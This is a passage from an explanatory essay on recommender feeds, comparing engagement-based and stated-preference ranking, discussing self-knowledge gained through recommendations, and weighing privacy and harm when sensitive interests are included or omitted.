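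The results give some support to both views. People rated tweets from the engagement-based feed 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than tweets from the chronological feed, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement-based feed would get a higher rating than a random chronological one about 52 times in 100, or about 45 times in 100 if both were political. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, so the extra time came with little extra satisfaction.

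Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking the ten tweets that each person had rated highest out of roughly 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards that side as the engagement-based feed did. In the Facebook study, by contrast, ranking by stated preferences would show people more posts from other racial and religious groups. Asking people what they want therefore doesn't reliably broaden a feed. The simulation could also choose only from those 20 or so tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed.

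A platform may be able to rely less on engagement without making people enjoy it less. In an experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026), a feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme users cut exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment of the platform. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. Neither this experiment nor the Twitter study tested whether people miss an interest that has disappeared from their feed.

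### Liked more, watched less

Instagram users can type their interests into an editable list, which allows a more direct comparison between what they say they want and how they react to what they are shown. Guo and colleagues at Meta looked at users with at least one declared interest and compared recommendations that matched a declared interest with all the others.

| | Matches a declared interest | Other recommendations |
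|---|---|---|
| Like rate | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive taps on feedback controls for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points higher | baseline |
| Viewing time per recommendation shown | 10% lower | baseline |

A defender of revealed preferences can compare these people to the man with the opera clips, because they approve of pottery videos and then scroll past them. On this view, a like takes only a moment and may express an ambition, while viewing time shows what holds someone's attention. A critic can treat the likes as better evidence, because people decide to press a button but often skip by reflex. Content that creates less of an urge to keep watching should also hold people for less time, even if they value it more.

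The figures can't settle the dispute because Meta did not assign the two sets of videos at random, so they may differ in other ways. Videos that match declared interests may be shorter, or may be about hobbies that attract more likes from everyone. Instagram also puts videos about newly declared interests in a few top positions before it has learned which ones a person enjoys, such as which pottery videos. In a separate check, a language model judged that about 13% of the matched videos were not on the topic.

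The extra skips probably explain only a small part of the 10% drop in viewing time. If people skip 40% of ordinary recommendations, skipping another 1.6 percentage points would reduce the number of videos they watch by less than 3%. Most of the drop would then have to come from shorter videos or from people leaving videos earlier.

Recommendations matching a declared interest had 1.9 times the like rate of videos that people opened through Instagram's search, a skip rate 8.4 percentage points lower and 26% more viewing time. But people who search may be looking for one particular video and quickly leave the rest, which could make the recommendations look better by comparison.

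A better test would withhold matching videos from a random half of the people who declare an interest, then ask both groups some weeks later how satisfied they are with their feeds. Meta has run a randomised experiment that switched off parts of the delivery system, but the published results cover only whether people received matching videos.

### Learning about oneself from a feed

The arguments so far assume that people know what they want, even if they don't always act on it. Brown questions this assumption in an account of authenticity, or being true to oneself. Authenticity partly means acting on desires one endorses on reflection. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but really wants to be a painter. She goes to work every day, so her behaviour doesn't show this. Authenticity also requires people to understand themselves well enough to know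 which desires to endorse.

Brown argues that recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires by design, because they learn from signals such as a few seconds of viewing, which barely count as decisions. But recommenders can also help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. These recommendations didn't match how she described herself until later, so when a profile and a person's self-description disagree, the self-description can be incomplete. House's story doesn't show how often this happens, since people whose feeds suggest the wrong identity have less reason to write about it.

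The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to relying on algorithms for self-knowledge. According to the abstract of *Listening to algorithms* on PhilPeople, Doyle compares this to using algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, people feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence. Brown explains that this evidence is actuarial, meaning it concerns what people in the same category tend to do. One of Doyle's examples is an Amazon wristband that infers its wearer's mood from tone of voice. Something seems wrong if a man says he is angry on the grounds that his wristband told him so. Doyle holds that it is up to each person what they believe, want and intend, and that people give up that authority if they let statistics about others decide for them.

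Brown replies that House did not defer to the algorithm. Neither does Hao, an imaginary married man in his mid-forties who already knows he is bisexual. He sees many posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people and begins to wonder how much his bisexuality matters. Only Hao can answer that question, and Doyle's objection applies only to people who uncritically accept an algorithm's conclusions about them. Brown adds that evidence about similar people can be a sensible guide to personal decisions. For example, someone deciding whether to have a child can reasonably ask how parenthood has suited people like her.

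This is a good answer for Hao, but a suggestion may be harder to treat as a question when a feed repeats it every day for months. Like Farah, Hao can't tell whether his feed reflects his clicks or his address.

Giving users more control over their feeds could also prevent discoveries like House's, because she probably wouldn't have asked for sapphic music. Brown suggests that platforms tell users what the platforms have noticed about them. A platform could tell a user that they often engage with content popular with LGBTQ+ people, and ask if they would like more. On a shared family tablet, though, that message could reveal something a family member has kept private.

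### People who would rather be left out

Hao's wife and some of his friends know that he is bisexual, but others don't. A fuller user model could give him a better feed, but it could also expose him. The same is true of a man with HIV, or a woman who has left her parents' religion and hasn't told them.

Someone looking over Hao's shoulder could guess such a trait from his feed, and anyone who picks up his phone could read it in a list of inferred interests. Advertisers, employees, hackers or courts might gain access to the company's records. The company could also use what it knows against the person's interests. Brown describes a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people feel "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", and the worry that advertisers could exploit those moments. In the EU, the GDPR allows companies to process data about health, religion and sexual orientation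 only under narrow conditions, such as explicit consent.

Whether an omission is a problem depends on what the person wants. Suppose a platform has 1,000 gay users, of whom 700 would like their user model to include their sexual orientation and 300 would not. The system infers it correctly for 80% of each group.

| | 700 who want it included | 300 who want it left out |
|---|---|---|
| In the user model | 560 wanted inclusions | 240 unwanted inclusions |
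| Not in the user model | 140 unwanted omissions | 60 chosen omissions |

Recall is 80%, and engineers could raise it to 100% by identifying the other 200 people. This would end 140 unwanted omissions but turn 60 chosen omissions into unwanted inclusions. If being exposed is five times as bad as being left out, the change would do more harm than good, because 60 × 5 is 300, which is more than 140. Recall treats all 200 omissions as errors, so researchers also need to ask people whether they want the trait included. (Wrong inferences can cause unwanted inclusions too, since a rumour that someone is gay can harm a straight person.)

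Even people who ask a platform to leave out an interest can't be sure it has done so. When someone removes an interest from Instagram's list, the system filters out matching videos. In a randomised experiment, Guo and colleagues at Meta also lowered the ranking of similar videos. Compared with the filter alone, this made removed interests 11.8% less likely to reappear on the same day and 24% less likely after four weeks. But the unlabelled numbers the ranking system uses may still reflect the interest. Instagram also stores the removal, so a man who asks for fewer videos about HIV leaves a record of that request.

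A platform also can't solve the problem by leaving out every sensitive trait. Instagram checks both inferred and typed interests for sensitivity, and shows an error message if it rejects a typed one. If a check like this blocked "living with HIV", it would protect people who want privacy but turn away those who want support. Asking each person for permission is better, although the request can reveal the trait. Their answer may also depend on the setting, since someone may want religious videos on her phone but not on the family television.

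People may also want a platform to take into account something they don't want to see. A woman being treated for cancer may want the system to use her diagnosis to keep cancer videos out of her evening feed. Her feed would then omit a major part of her life because the system represented her well.

Privacy doesn't justify leaving out interests that few people need to hide, such as beekeeping. And if a company already infers a sensitive trait to sell advertising, it can't convincingly cite privacy as its reason for ignoring that trait in the feed.

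### When does an omission count as a harm?

An omission that someone didn't choose may still be too trivial to count as a harm. The clearest harm is a loss of welfare, meaning that the person would be better off with the interest in her feed. Researchers could test for this by finding people whose feeds have dropped an interest, restoring it for a random half, and asking everyone several weeks later how satisfied they are. If, for example, people skip the restored poems and ask for the football back, the recommender's estimate of their interests was correct. Likes and viewing time aren't enough, because they can conflict, as they did on Instagram. The experiment would also have to be large. Detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations takes about 4,400 people in each of the two groups, and an effect of 0.18 takes about 480.

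People can also lose an opportunity while remaining satisfied with their feed. A beekeeper who misses a warning about disease in nearby hives won't rate her feed any lower, because she doesn't know the warning existed. To prove this kind of harm, researchers would have to show that the recommender showed the warning to similar users but not to her, and that she would have acted on it. For job adverts or courses, researchers could randomly vary who sees the listings and count how many people in each group apply. Creators can similarly lose an audience that would have enjoyed their work.

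Misrecognition means treating people as something they are not, or as only part of who they are. Farah could enjoy her feed and miss nothing useful, yet still object to being treated as a conservative Muslim. The main evidence is her own account, which researchers should record more than once, since people can change their minds about themselves, as House did. The mistake must also concern something that matters to her identity, so wrongly treating her as a tennis fan probably wouldn't count. Researchers have a stronger case if the mistake appears somewhere people can see it, such as a feed, an advert or a list of interests, because a sceptic may doubt that numbers nobody reads can amount to misrecognition.

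Unequal service harms a group even if no member notices. To show it, researchers need a measure of quality that is comparable across groups, and star ratings may not be if some groups rate more generously. Researchers also have to decide which explanations would excuse a gap. If women get worse recommendations because more of them have rare tastes, adjusting for taste removes the gap from the statistics but doesn't improve their feeds. Service is also unequal when there are too few items that suit a group, even though better ranking can't fix that. Finally, researchers need to know how many people in each group chose to keep a trait out of their user model, or they may interpret a group's stronger preference for privacy as worse service.
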